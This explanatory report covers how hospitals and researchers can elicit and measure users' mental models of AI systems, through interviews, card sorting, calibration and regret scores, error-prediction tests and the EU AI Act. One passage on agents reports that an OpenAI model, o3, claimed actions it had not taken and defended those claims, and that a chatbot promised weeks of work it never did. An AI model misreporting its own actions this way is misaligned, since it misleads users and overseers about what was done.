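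A missing arrow is weaker evidence, because she may have forgotten it or run out of patience. A drawing also mostly shows which things a person thinks are connected. She could get every arrow right and still believe a quiet screen means a stable patient.

Card sorting shows more directly where users think the error boundary lies. Each card describes a situation, such as "no temperature since this morning", "the patient is 16" or "the patient takes a beta blocker", a drug that can keep the pulse low even when someone is very ill. The nurse sorts the cards into situations she thinks the alert can handle, situations it may get wrong, and situations she isn't sure about. Or she can make and name her own piles, which shows which situations she considers alike.

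The researcher chooses the cards, so the exercise will miss any user belief she didn't think of. The cards also give hints. A nurse who has never connected beta blockers with the alert may see the problem when she reads the card, and sort it correctly. The exercise would then overstate what she knew on her last shift.

### Comprehension scales

On a comprehension scale, users rate how far they agree with statements such as "I know what kinds of mistakes the alert makes". Every nurse in a hospital can complete one in a minute, and the hospital can repeat it after the system is updated. The scale measures how well people think they understand the system, so it is useful only if they can tell when they don't understand it.

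*Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which users could mostly say what an AI system could do. The researchers recruited 58 players of Stall Catchers, an online game that supports Alzheimer's research. Players watch videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and decide whether the blood is flowing or has stalled. The researchers added a simulated assistant that was right 75% of the time and randomly assigned each player to one of three versions that made different mistakes. Players judged 40 videos with the assistant's advice, learning the correct answer after each, and then judged 40 more with advice but without the answers.

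At the end, 72% of players said they did not know, or were unsure whether they knew, which types of errors the assistant made. The same share said they did not understand, or were unsure whether they understood, how it reached its decisions. The researchers also asked players which vessels the assistant got wrong more often.

| Version of the assistant | Errors on 20 stalled vessels | Errors on 20 flowing vessels | Players who answered "more on stalled" | Players who answered "equal" | Players who answered "more on flowing" |
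|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 3 | 12 | 4 |
| Missed many stalls | 9 | 1 | 4 | 11 | 2 |
| Raised many false alarms | 1 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 5 |

Only nine of the 33 players with one of the two lopsided versions gave the right answer, compared with the 11 or so expected if they had picked among the three answers at random. Twelve of the 19 players with the balanced version were right, but nearly two-thirds of players answered "equal" whichever version they had. "Equal" is a natural answer for someone who doesn't know, so those 12 may have known no more than the rest.

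Players rejected about two-thirds of the wrong recommendations from the version that raised many false alarms, compared with about half from the version that missed many stalls. Inkpen and colleagues point to the players' own skill to explain the difference. Players were already better at recognising flowing vessels, so they could reject a false alarm without knowing that the assistant was prone to them. From their behaviour alone, an observer might have concluded that they had learned to distrust the false alarms.

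### Why trust scores don't measure understanding

The Stall Catchers players also rated the assistant's performance from 1 to 5. Their average rating rose from 2.45 after the videos with feedback to 3.32 after the videos without it, most likely because they no longer saw the assistant's mistakes. It was right 75% of the time in both. By the end, the average ratings for the three versions were almost identical, at 3.35, 3.31 and 3.29, even though one version missed nine in 20 stalls and another missed only one in 20.

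People can also find a system useful without knowing how it fails. Fifty-four percent of players said the assistant was helpful. If the same people answered both questions, at least a quarter of players found it helpful but either were unsure whether they knew which errors it made or said they did not know.

These were ratings of performance and usefulness rather than a full trust questionnaire, but a general trust score has the same limitation. Suppose the ward's alert gives the right result for 90 patients in 100. Two nurses each trust its result for 90 of the 100 patients and give it the same score. One distrusts only the ten wrong results, so she judges all 100 correctly. The other distrusts ten correct results and trusts the ten wrong ones, so she misjudges 20.

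A trust score can still help show whether staff are willing to use a system. In the Stall Catchers experiment, the 30 players who became more accurate with the assistant rated it above themselves on average (3.43 against 2.87). The 11 who became less accurate rated it below themselves (3.09 against 3.55), though that difference could be due to chance. Players gave these ratings after the task, so a good experience with the assistant may have led to the high ratings rather than resulted from them.

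Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (2021), found that experiments on trust in AI often don't build a definition of trust into their design, which can lead to exaggerated claims and results that are hard to compare. A hospital that runs a trust survey should therefore define what it is measuring, and ask staff separately which cases they expect the system to get wrong.

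### Choosing a method

*Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026) reviews 88 empirical studies that elicited people's mental models of AI systems. It examines how each study defined and elicited mental models, what type of mental model its method assumed, and how these choices varied with the type of AI system.

Some studies evaluate a particular system, while others explore people's everyday theories about a whole class of systems. A ward that wants to prevent errors needs to evaluate its own alert. An interviewer who asks nurses how "AI" works may hear about chatbots and films and learn nothing about what they expect the alert to do when an observation is missing.

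Researchers have traditionally distinguished beliefs about how a system behaves from beliefs about how it works inside. The review found that studies also treat mental models as analogies, or as ideas about the system as if it were a person. An interviewer should record remarks that express either. A nurse who says that the alert "keeps an eye on him" may be using a figure of speech or may believe that the software monitors the patient continuously. A follow-up question about what happens between two sets of observations would show which she means.

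Researchers also chose methods based more on the kind of system and the habits of their research community than on any theory of mental models, particularly in studies of predictive and explainable AI and of self-driving or driver-assistance vehicles. A hospital that copies a published study's method may therefore be following a habit of that research community. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy offer nine practical guidelines intended to make the choice more deliberate. On the ward, a drawing would help show which records staff think reach the alert, and a think-aloud session would help show how nurses respond when the screen shows no alert.

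The timing of the questions also matters, because users' beliefs change with use. *Investigating the effect of Mental Models in User Interaction* (2024) asked people about their mental models before and after they used a dialogue system, and found that these models significantly affected how they interacted with it. A ward could interview new nurses before their first shift with the alert and again a month later to see which false beliefs experience had corrected.

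### An interview guide for the ward alert

The guide below takes about 20 minutes. The facts in the last column describe the invented alert, so another ward would have to replace them with its own.

| What the question exposes | Question | Fact to compare with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Tell me about the last time the alert went off for one of your patients. What did you do? | None; the answer shows which checks the nurse makes |
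| Silence | You start your shift and there is no alert for bed 6. What does that tell you? | The score is low, or nobody has entered observations lately |
| Silence | Have you had a patient who got worse without an alert? Why do you think that happened? | The patient's record for that day |
| Range | Which patients would you not rely on it for? | The developers tested it only on adults who weren't pregnant |
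| Range | Your patient has just started a drug that slows the pulse. How would that affect the alert? | It doesn't read the drug chart, so the score may be too low |
| Missing data | It was a busy night and nobody entered a breathing rate at 2 a.m. What did the alert do? | It reused the last value, which could be up to 12 hours old |
| Missing data | His oxygen level drops between two rounds of observations. When would the alert react? | Only after someone enters a new set of observations |
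| Gaps in the account | A new nurse starts tomorrow. What would you warn her about? | All of the above |

The questions about silence come before those about missing data because a nurse who has just heard that a value can be missing may realise that a quiet screen isn't always reassuring, and give a better answer than she would have given without that prompt.

After each answer, the interviewer asks how the nurse knows, how sure she is and what she would do next. Knowing the source of a belief helps to identify the remedy, since a belief that came from a sales presentation needs a different correction from one that came from a run of lucky cases. What she would do next shows whether the belief is dangerous. Suppose she says that no alert for bed 6 means the patient is stable. Her mistake may do little harm if she would examine him at the start of the shift anyway, but it could delay his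 treatment if she would leave him until last.

The interviewer shouldn't correct a nurse's mistakes about the system until the end of the interview, because a correction would affect later answers. The interviewer should then correct every dangerous mistake, since the nurse may be back with patients within minutes. A second interview with the same nurse will therefore partly measure the effect of the first.

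A dozen interviews will find most of the common beliefs but can't show how common each one is. If one nurse in five holds a particular false belief, 12 interviews with randomly chosen nurses have a 93% chance of including at least one who holds it. For a belief held by one nurse in ten, the chance is 72%. But if three of the 12 nurses hold a belief, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 57%. To estimate the share, the ward would need to ask many more of its staff the relevant questions, including those who work nights.

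### Systems that act across files and applications

The facts about the ward's alert fit in a paragraph. An AI agent that opens files, uses other applications and searches the web can do far more, and its abilities depend on its settings and on which applications it can reach. So an interviewer can't list all the facts about the agent beforehand, and users may not know which parts of it to describe.

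Some mistaken beliefs about agents also concern what the system does while it works, so users can't detect the mistake from the finished work. Sanchez and colleagues give the example of a programmer who believes that a coding agent can't read the files named in a .gitignore list. Programmers use this list to keep certain files, sometimes including ones with passwords, out of a project's shared record. If the agent can read these files, it may send sensitive data to an outside company while still writing good code. Asking the programmer how well the agent writes code wouldn't reveal her mistake. The interviewer would have to show her a list of files and ask which ones the agent could open.

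The right answer can also differ between two people who use products with the same name. O'Brien and colleagues note that OpenAI introduced a tool for running Python code with GPT-4 in 2023, at first only for paying subscribers who switched it on, and later made it a default feature. If two colleagues both said "it tests my code before giving it to me", one might therefore have been describing something plausible and the other something impossible. An interviewer has to record the product, version, subscription and settings before she can judge an answer.

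Users can pick up false beliefs from the system itself. O'Brien and colleagues cite an analysis which found that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, frequently claimed to have taken actions it had not taken and defended those claims when users challenged them. They also describe a chatbot that told a user a task would take several weeks, and the user came back weeks later to ask how it was going. In an interview, he could have given a confident and detailed account of work that never took place.

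Chat logs can help an interviewer decide what to ask. O'Brien and colleagues analysed 500 conversations about Python programming from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The chatbot in these conversations could not search the web, run code, accept uploaded files or remember earlier sessions, so a request to read a web page suggested that the user thought it could. The researchers found signs that users wrongly expected the chatbot to access the web, run code, produce images and other non-text output, and reach files on their computers.

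A user who pastes in a link may only be testing whether it works, so the request is only evidence of a potential misconception. In a workplace, an interviewer could resolve the doubt by showing users their request and asking what they expected to happen. The interview should take place within a day or two, before users forget and start to reconstruct an answer from what the system did next.

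## Testing whether users can predict the system's errors

To measure how many of a system's errors a nurse would miss, a hospital can give her cases in which it already knows whether the system was right, ask her whether the system was right in each, and score her answers. An interview can show that she misunderstands the system, but it can't measure how many errors she would miss.

A hospital could ask a user to estimate how often the system is right overall, or to predict whether each output is right. It could also have the user accept or override each output, with a reward or penalty that depends on the result. A user can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

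### Two nurses with the same tool

Suppose a tool classifies photographs of surgical wounds as infected or not infected. A hospital tests two nurses on 100 photographs, of which the tool classifies 80 correctly. When a nurse doubts the tool's answer, she takes over the case and decides for herself. Each nurse is right on 70% of the cases she takes over.

Suppose two nurses review the same 100 answers from a tool that is right 80% of the time. Nurse A estimates the accuracy correctly but can't tell which answers are wrong, so she doubts 20 at random. Nurse B underestimates the accuracy at 70% and doubts 30 answers, 15 of which are wrong.

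| | Nurse A | Nurse B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of the tool's accuracy (in fact 80%) | 80% | 70% |
| Wrong answers she doubts | 4 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Correct answers she doubts | 16 of 80 | 15 of 80 |
| Correct answers she accepts | 64 | 65 |
| Cases she gets right after taking over | 14 of 20 | 21 of 30 |
| Total correct | 78 | 86 |

Nurse A's total is lower than the 80 the tool would have got right alone. Nurse B's total is higher than the tool's, although her estimate of its overall accuracy is off by ten points. A user can therefore estimate the tool's overall accuracy well and still be poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. A hospital that asked only for the overall estimate would have picked the wrong nurse as the safer user.

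### Formulas for scoring a test

Two simple shares describe how well a user discriminates:

share of errors caught = wrong outputs she doubts ÷ all wrong outputs

share of correct outputs doubted = correct outputs she doubts ÷ all correct outputs

Nurse A catches 20% of the system's errors and doubts 20% of its correct answers. The shares are equal because she doubts answers at random. Nurse B catches 75% of the errors and doubts 19% of the correct answers. The hospital needs both figures, since a nurse who doubted everything would catch every error.

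If users give a probability for each case instead of a yes or no, the hospital can also measure their calibration. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, use the expected calibration error. The researcher sorts the cases into groups by the user's confidence, and in each group compares her average confidence with the share of outputs that were right:

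calibration error = sum over all groups of (cases in the group ÷ all cases) × |average confidence − share right|

Suppose a nurse is 90% confident in 50 of a tool's answers, of which 40 are right, and 60% confident in another 50, of which 35 are right. Her calibration error is 0.5 × |0.9 − 0.8| + 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.7| = 0.1. Her average confidence is 75% and the tool is right 75% of the time, so comparing only the averages would miss that she was overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second.

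Nurse A would have a calibration error of zero if she said "80%" for every photograph, even though that answer wouldn't distinguish correct outputs from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues therefore also report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a user was more confident in a randomly chosen correct output than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties usually count as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If accepting an output counts as high confidence and doubting it as low, nurse A scores 0.5 and nurse B scores 0.78.

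In a decision test, the hospital can also calculate regret:

regret = best possible score − actual score

With one point per correct case, a nurse who doubted exactly the 20 wrong answers would score 80 + 14 = 94. Nurse A's regret is 16 and nurse B's is 8.

Regret combines the loss from doubting too many or too few outputs with the loss from failing to pick out the incorrect ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates the two by calculating the best possible score for someone who accepts the system's advice as often as the user does. In a simplified version of this method, a nurse who doubts 30 answers, as Nurse B does, could score at most 91, by including all 20 incorrect ones. Nurse B therefore loses 3 points by doubting too often and 5 by doubting correct answers in place of incorrect ones. Nurse A doubts exactly the right number,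 so she loses all 16 of her points by failing to tell incorrect answers from correct ones.

The full method counts only cases in which the person and the system disagree. It compares users with someone who makes the best possible use of the same information, rather than someone who knows every answer, because some errors leave no visible sign and it would be unfair to blame a nurse for missing them.

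Guo and colleagues applied the method to a 2021 experiment by Bansal and others, in which people answered law school admission questions with AI advice. Bansal and others had suggested that explanations failed to help because they led people to over-rely on the AI. In the reanalysis, people did accept the advice too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting it on the wrong questions, so simply persuading people to trust the AI less would have helped little.

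*Beyond AI advice*, a 2026 paper, makes a similar separation using signal detection theory, a way of modelling how people pick out real signals from noise. It gives each user a discrimination ability and a response bias, the tendency to accept or reject advice whatever its quality. A neutral bias is best if the person and the AI are equally accurate, but if the AI is more accurate, the person gains by leaning towards acceptance. Because the best bias depends on who is more accurate, a hospital can't set one ideal override rate for all its staff.

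### Estimating how often a system is right

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) compared people's estimates of AI systems' scores with their estimates of other people's scores. In January 2023, 203 online workers in the United States each answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of another agent, which was an LLM for about half of the participants and a person from a pilot study for the rest. The researchers chose LLMs that were about as accurate as those people on each topic. They paid a bonus of up to $2 for good estimates and told two-thirds of the participants the true scores after each set.

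Participants who never learned the true scores rated the AI an average of 3.0 points higher than themselves, and the other person 0.8 points higher. Those who learned the scores adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. At the end, they still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points higher than equally accurate people, and the less accurate systems about 0.2 points higher.

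To study the beliefs behind these estimates, Kelly and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that infers ability and difficulty from people's answers. Neither can be observed directly. A student who gets six out of 12 may be weak and have taken an easy paper, or be strong and have taken a hard one. But if many students take several papers, the results show which papers are hard, and a student's scores can then be judged against the difficulty of the papers she took. In its basic form, the score x of person i on question set j depends on the difference between the person's ability, a, and the set's difficulty, d:

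x(i, j) = f(a(i) − d(j))

The function f turns the difference between ability (a) and difficulty (d) into a score, with some random variation. In the version Kelly and colleagues used, the chance of a right answer is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − d)). Someone with an ability of 1 would have a 73% chance on questions of difficulty 0, 50% at difficulty 1 and 27% at difficulty 2. With 12 questions at each level, they would get about nine, six and three right.

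The researchers then put participants' estimates into the equation in place of real scores. The equation then gives the ability a participant attributes to the other agent and how hard she thinks the questions are for that agent. The researchers compared a version that gave each agent a single ability with one that gave it a separate ability for each topic. The second version better predicted estimates that the researchers had held back, so participants formed ideas about the agents' strengths and weaknesses.

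Participants expected an AI system's abilities to be much more highly correlated than another person's, although the real correlations were similar. This affected their estimates for the less accurate AI systems. After the first four sets, one on each topic, they lowered their estimates by a similar amount for all four topics, even though they had been underestimating the AI on mathematics and video games. In the last round, their estimates for each topic were still too close to the AI's overall average.

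A doctor who reasons this way and finds a mistake in one section of a discharge summary might distrust all the other sections equally, including those the software handles well.

The participants were online workers judging early models on trivia, so the size of the overestimate may be different for clinicians or current systems. Participants also gave only totals out of 12, so Nurse A could have earned most of the bonus without being able to identify the wrong answers.

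### Predicting errors case by case

In the first experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, 122 people in the United States each saw 40 questions with an LLM's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o. The average AUCs for these estimates were between 0.59 and 0.60, only slightly better than guessing.

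The models' confidence scores, which participants couldn't see, separated right from wrong answers better than participants did, with AUCs from 0.75 to 0.78. Participants had to rely on the wording of the answers, which could mislead them. In a second experiment, participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling which were right.

Most participants also lacked the knowledge to check the answers. When they chose a different answer from the LLM's on the multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the LLM was right on 39% of the same questions. Doubting the LLM made their results slightly worse, as it did for nurse A.

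Even a fairly high AUC can come with many false alarms. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), LLMs' confidence scores typically reach AUCs of 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In the paper's example, a model would have to discard more than half of its valid answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. A nurse whose predictions had a similar AUC might have to doubt many correct outputs to catch most of the wrong ones.

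Experts can do better than the people in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a system in which three LLM agents rate teaching videos. The researchers planted errors in some of the system's outputs and asked experts how far they agreed with each one. The experts' AUC was 0.77. When the researchers counted only clear disagreement as doubt, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and doubted 10% of the correct outputs. A looser definition of doubt would have raised the share of errors caught, but probably also the share of correct outputs doubted. The tasks and errors were too different from those in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments to show how much of the difference in performance came from expertise.

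The experts could also revise their own ratings after seeing the system's. They revised 21% of ratings when the output contained a planted error and 17% when it was correct. An expert who recognises that an output is wrong has good reason to keep her own rating, so the small difference doesn't show that the experts could barely tell wrong outputs from correct ones. A hospital that records only what staff change could underestimate how well they spot errors, so it should also ask which outputs they doubted.

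### Deciding with something at stake

*Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, June 2026) describes a test in which doubting the system had a drawback. Forty-five online participants worked through 16 question sets. In each set, they could listen to a short French passage, sentence by sentence, and read a machine translation by Whisper, a widely used speech system. They also saw a multiple-choice question in English about the passage.

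Participants chose which sentences to send for professional re-translation. A separate program, rather than the participants, then answered the question from the resulting text, so participants couldn't rely on general knowledge. The researchers used only questions that the program answered correctly from a perfect translation, so a wrong answer meant that the participant had left in an error that affected the answer.

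If the program answered correctly, the participant earned 12 points, minus an equal share of those points for each sentence re-translated. With four sentences, each re-translation took away three points, so re-translating all four left none. If the program answered wrongly, the participant lost six points.

This rule determines how suspicious a participant should be. Suppose only one of the four sentences might contain a serious error, with probability p. Re-translating that sentence always earns 9 points. Accepting it earns 12 points if it has no serious error and loses 6 if it does, for an average of 12 − 18p. The participant should therefore re-translate it if p is greater than 1/6.

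Two simple strategies also score poorly under the rule. In 11 of the 16 sets, the machine translation contained an error that changed the program's answer. Someone who accepted every translation would get five questions right and score −6 points, while someone who re-translated everything would get all 16 right but score zero. Participants averaged 45 points and got 68% of questions right. If every passage had four sentences and each faulty translation had one serious error, a perfect participant would have scored 159.

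Scores and accuracy rose over the 16 sets and regret fell. Han and colleagues interpret this as participants refining their mental models of the translation system, though some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the scoring. People with intermediate French improved fastest. Fluent speakers had the highest scores overall but improved more slowly, perhaps because they did well from the start. Regret rose among people with only basic French, who tended to send more and more sentences for re-translation to avoid the penalty, without getting better at choosing them.

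The link with language skill may be somewhat overstated. The researchers started with participants' ratings of their own French, then moved some people up or down based on how well they judged the quality of other machine translations. This made people who were good at spotting bad translations more likely to end up in the fluent group.

Regret fell fastest on translations that were incomplete or unnatural, and on those where the system had probably misheard similar sounds or noisy speech. It changed little for errors with rare words and names, but among basic and intermediate speakers it was already lower for these errors than for any other type. These speakers seem to have been wary of such words from the start. Participants most often said they had learned to look for unnatural, literal translation.

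Participants were worst at using the topic as a cue. Whisper's translations were generally poorer for passages about sport than for those about science, and the researchers had chosen mostly sports passages for the faulty sets and mostly science passages for the sound ones. A participant who became more suspicious of sports passages would have done well, but few seem to have noticed the pattern. The cues they did learn were in the sentence in front of them, so they could still miss an error in fluent, plausible English, much as the doctors in the emergency department trial missed wrongly expanded abbreviations.

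A third of the participants had no extra help, a third saw the system's transcript of the French, and a third saw likely errors highlighted in the English.

| Help | Average score, basic French | Average score, intermediate | Average score, fluent | Average score, all | Questions right, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.6 | 30.0 | 71.0 | 46.9 | 64.6% |
| Transcript | 34.0 | 56.7 | 54.2 | 49.8 | 68.0% |
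| Highlighted errors | 41.8 | 34.1 | 43.0 | 38.5 | 70.0% |

Transcripts helped intermediate speakers a great deal, probably by showing where the system had misheard a word. This gain was statistically significant, but the small gain from highlights was not. The comparison between transcripts and no help involved only 11 intermediate speakers, so other studies would need to repeat it before anyone redesigned a translation app. Basic and fluent speakers scored lower with transcripts than without. Han and colleagues suggest that fluent speakers may have read the transcript instead of listening carefully.

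Highlighting produced the most correct answers but the lowest scores, because participants often re-translated highlighted text even when it didn't matter to the question. They caught more errors but did not learn to judge which ones were important. The highlights were probably better than a real app could provide, because the software that made them had an accurate English version of what the speaker had said.

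The low scores depend on the six-point penalty for a wrong answer, so they don't show that highlighting is a bad idea everywhere. If participants had lost about 16 points for each wrong answer and behaved the same way, those with highlights would have done as well as those with no help. Highlighting might be worth the extra requests in a hospital, where a mistranslated drug instruction can do far more harm than requesting a second translation. A workplace test should therefore base its rewards on the real consequences of a missed error and an unnecessary check.

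### Choosing cases for a workplace test

The hospital with the wound tool could start by collecting photographs that the current version has recently classified and having specialists establish the right answer for each without seeing the tool's answer. If the tool is wrong once in 50 cases in everyday use, a random sample of 100 would contain two errors on average, with a 13% chance of containing none. The hospital would learn how often staff doubt correct answers, but almost nothing about how many errors they catch.

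A better method is to collect errors separately and add them to a random sample of correct answers. Even 20 errors give only a rough result for one nurse. If she catches 15, her true rate could plausibly be from about 53% to 89%. If she catches four out of five, the range is about 38% to 96%. A short test can show how a group of staff is doing, but it is a poor basis for judging individuals.

The test should use errors that the tool really made. Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, used simulated errors because the images that a real model gets wrong may differ from those it gets right, and they wanted to study error frequency without that complication. A hospital that is testing users' mental models needs those differences, because users have to learn them.

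However, the selection must not create a pattern that doesn't exist in practice. If all the errors came from dark photographs and all the correct answers from well-lit ones, a nurse could get a perfect score by doubting dark photographs. On the ward, where the tool gets most dark photographs right, the same habit would make her doubt many correct answers. For each error, the test should therefore include some similar cases that the tool got right.

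Glaring errors can also influence users' opinions too much. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI system that looked for people in images. In one comparison, the average rating was 94 when the system found everyone, 73 when it missed people in a plausible way and 51 when the miss was implausible. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people thought a system was less accurate if its errors were on easy tasks. A test with too many glaring errors may therefore lower users' estimates of the system's accuracy without showing how they would handle its ordinary mistakes.

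The test must also include some cases where staff can improve on the tool. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on fake hotel reviews in which the AI was consistently better than the participants. Even perfectly combining the participants' judgments with the AI's would have gained very little over always following the AI, so the experiment was poorly suited to showing whether people and AI could do better together.

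### How an unrealistic error rate distorts the result

A test with many AI errors overstates how well users will catch them at work, because people often miss things that are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which people searched for a target in a series of displays. They missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

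Clinical experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Cancer remained rare, at about 1% of cases, and the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 inserted cancers (30%). Later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed only 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work.

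The radiologists knew they were in a study when they worked in the laboratory, so the two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the result, because the radiologists had more reason to be careful with what seemed to be real patients.

The targets in these studies were shapes and tumours, but Matzen and colleagues found a similar effect for AI errors when they varied a simulated system's accuracy from 50% to 95%. Participants looked for a T among similar shapes, with a box around whatever the system had supposedly found. They were less likely to notice the system's errors when it was highly accurate, even though the instructions had warned them that it could be wrong. Its missed targets were much harder to notice than its false alarms. A wound test made up mostly of false alarms would therefore make users seem better at spotting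 the tool's errors than they are if its usual mistake is to miss infections.

A high error rate in a test can also make habitual doubt look more useful than it is. On the 100 test photographs, half of nurse B's doubts were justified, and she raised the number of correct answers from 80 to 86. Suppose she now uses the tool on 1,000 photographs at its everyday error rate of one in 50, and still catches 75% of its errors and doubts 19% of its correct answers.

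| | Test | Everyday work |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 100 | 1,000 |
| Errors by the tool | 20 | 20 |
| Errors she doubts | 15 | 15 |
| Correct answers she doubts | 15 | 184 |
| Share of her doubts that are justified | 50% | 8% |
| Total correct, tool alone | 80 | 980 |
| Total correct, with nurse B | 86 | 935 |

She distinguishes the system's errors from its correct answers as well as before, but now she does more harm than good. Because she is right on 70% of the cases she takes over, she should take over only when the chance of an error is above 30%. In the test, more than 30% of the answers she doubted were wrong, but in everyday work the share is well below that. She would probably become more trusting as she saw fewer errors, and would then leave many more correct answers alone but let more wrong ones through. The hospital can recalculate the totals for the real error rate, as in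 the table, but the test alone can't show how much her behaviour would change.

To find out, it could add a few known errors to everyday work, as Evans and colleagues did. Their radiologists had consented to the study, and an ethics board had approved it. The inserted cases had fictitious names and could not enter the official records. Radiologists learned that a case had been inserted only when they tried to file an abnormal report, and none reported noticing beforehand. Each radiologist saw only about eight of the 100 cases, so the researchers treated the whole department as a single reader. A test of the wound tool would need similar safeguards so that no patient's treatment depended on a planted error.

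Rewards in a test may also make people more careful than they usually are. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that reward weakens the tendency to miss rare targets. A hospital that offers a prize for the best score may therefore measure staff's best effort rather than their performance on an ordinary shift.

### Whether to give feedback

If the hospital tells nurses after each photograph whether the tool was right, they also learn about the tool during the test. Kelly and colleagues' participants changed their estimates most over the first four to six sets, so an average over the whole session would have mixed their initial beliefs with what they learned during it. Matzen and colleagues gave no feedback, which is also closer to most clinical work.

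The hospital could test nurses on 50 photographs without feedback to measure what they already believe, then on another 50 with feedback to see whether they can learn the pattern of errors. It should spread the types of error evenly between the two sets. If nurses still catch few errors by the end, the pattern may be too hard to learn from examples, or the photographs may not contain the information they need.

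Afterwards, the hospital should go through the missed errors with each nurse. A repeat test will need new photographs, since she may remember the old ones. After every update to the tool, it will also need a new set of errors.

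## Telling and teaching users what the system can do

Once a hospital knows which of a system's errors its staff miss, it can tell them about those errors. The simplest way is to give them a document. With more effort, the hospital can show a warning on the screen beside cases that the system often gets wrong, or have staff practise on selected cases before they use the system with patients.

### What developers supply and what clinicians ask for

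Manufacturers write instructions for use, which cover a product's purpose, operation and hazards. Many AI developers also publish model cards, short documents that describe what a model is for, what data it was trained on and how it performed in tests. In 2020, Sendak and colleagues proposed a one-page "Model Facts" label for clinicians, which includes directions for use and warnings.

*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) cites a study in which Cai and colleagues (2019) asked 21 pathologists what they wanted to know about an AI system before working with it. The pathologists asked about its strengths and limitations and what its developers had designed it to achieve. They also wanted to know its "point of view", such as how strictly it judged borderline samples, because they know this about the colleagues they ask for second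 opinions.

Developers tend to emphasise different information from what users want. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and act on it within their existing work, and their needs varied with their role and the clinical situation. The AI experts focused more on technical characteristics and performance metrics. The clinicians also described having little legal or organisational support when they were uncertain or an output was wrong. A label could provide a small part of that support by naming someone to call.

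Clinicians often can't act on a performance figure until someone converts it into the chance that a given answer is wrong. Suppose the label on a wound-photograph tool correctly states that it recognises 80% of infected wounds and 90% of uninfected ones. A nurse who sees the answer "not infected" needs to know how often that answer is wrong. On a ward where 10% of wounds are infected, 1,000 photographs include 100 infected wounds, of which the tool misses 20, and 900 uninfected ones, of which it correctly identifies 810. So 20 of its 830 "not infected" answers are wrong, or about 2%. On a ward where 30% of wounds are infected, 60 of 690 are wrong, or about 9%. The manufacturer can't print one figure that fits both wards, but each hospital can calculate its own from its infection rates.

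*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents a "human-AI card" whose design draws on Cai and colleagues' study. The card lists the system's inputs, outputs, training data and aim, the average accuracy of the system and of people, and the system's accuracy on particular groups of cases. One card described a system that looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads. The system was right on 78% of images overall, but on 90% of those with more than five traffic lights, 62% of those with one to four, and 86% of those with none.

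A user can't apply these figures directly, because she doesn't know how many traffic lights an image contains until she has answered the question. The groups she could more easily recognise, such as images with no cars (83%) or few pedestrians (76%), were closer to the average. A hospital that writes a similar card should describe failures in terms of features staff can see before they decide, such as a dark photograph.

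The experiments with this card can't show whether it helped, because all the participants saw it, including those who received no further teaching.

### What the law requires

Article 13 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions that state its purpose, its accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, the instructions must also state how the system performs for particular groups of people. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias, and override its output. Article 26 requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

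These three articles cover only high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices but may not include a program that drafts discharge summaries. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems, some to 2 December 2027 and others to 2 August 2028.

Article 4, which is broader, was adopted in 2024 and required providers and users of any AI system to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had enough "AI literacy" for the systems they worked with. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on itself and national governments to encourage AI literacy training. Employers should check the amended article before relying on the 2024 wording.

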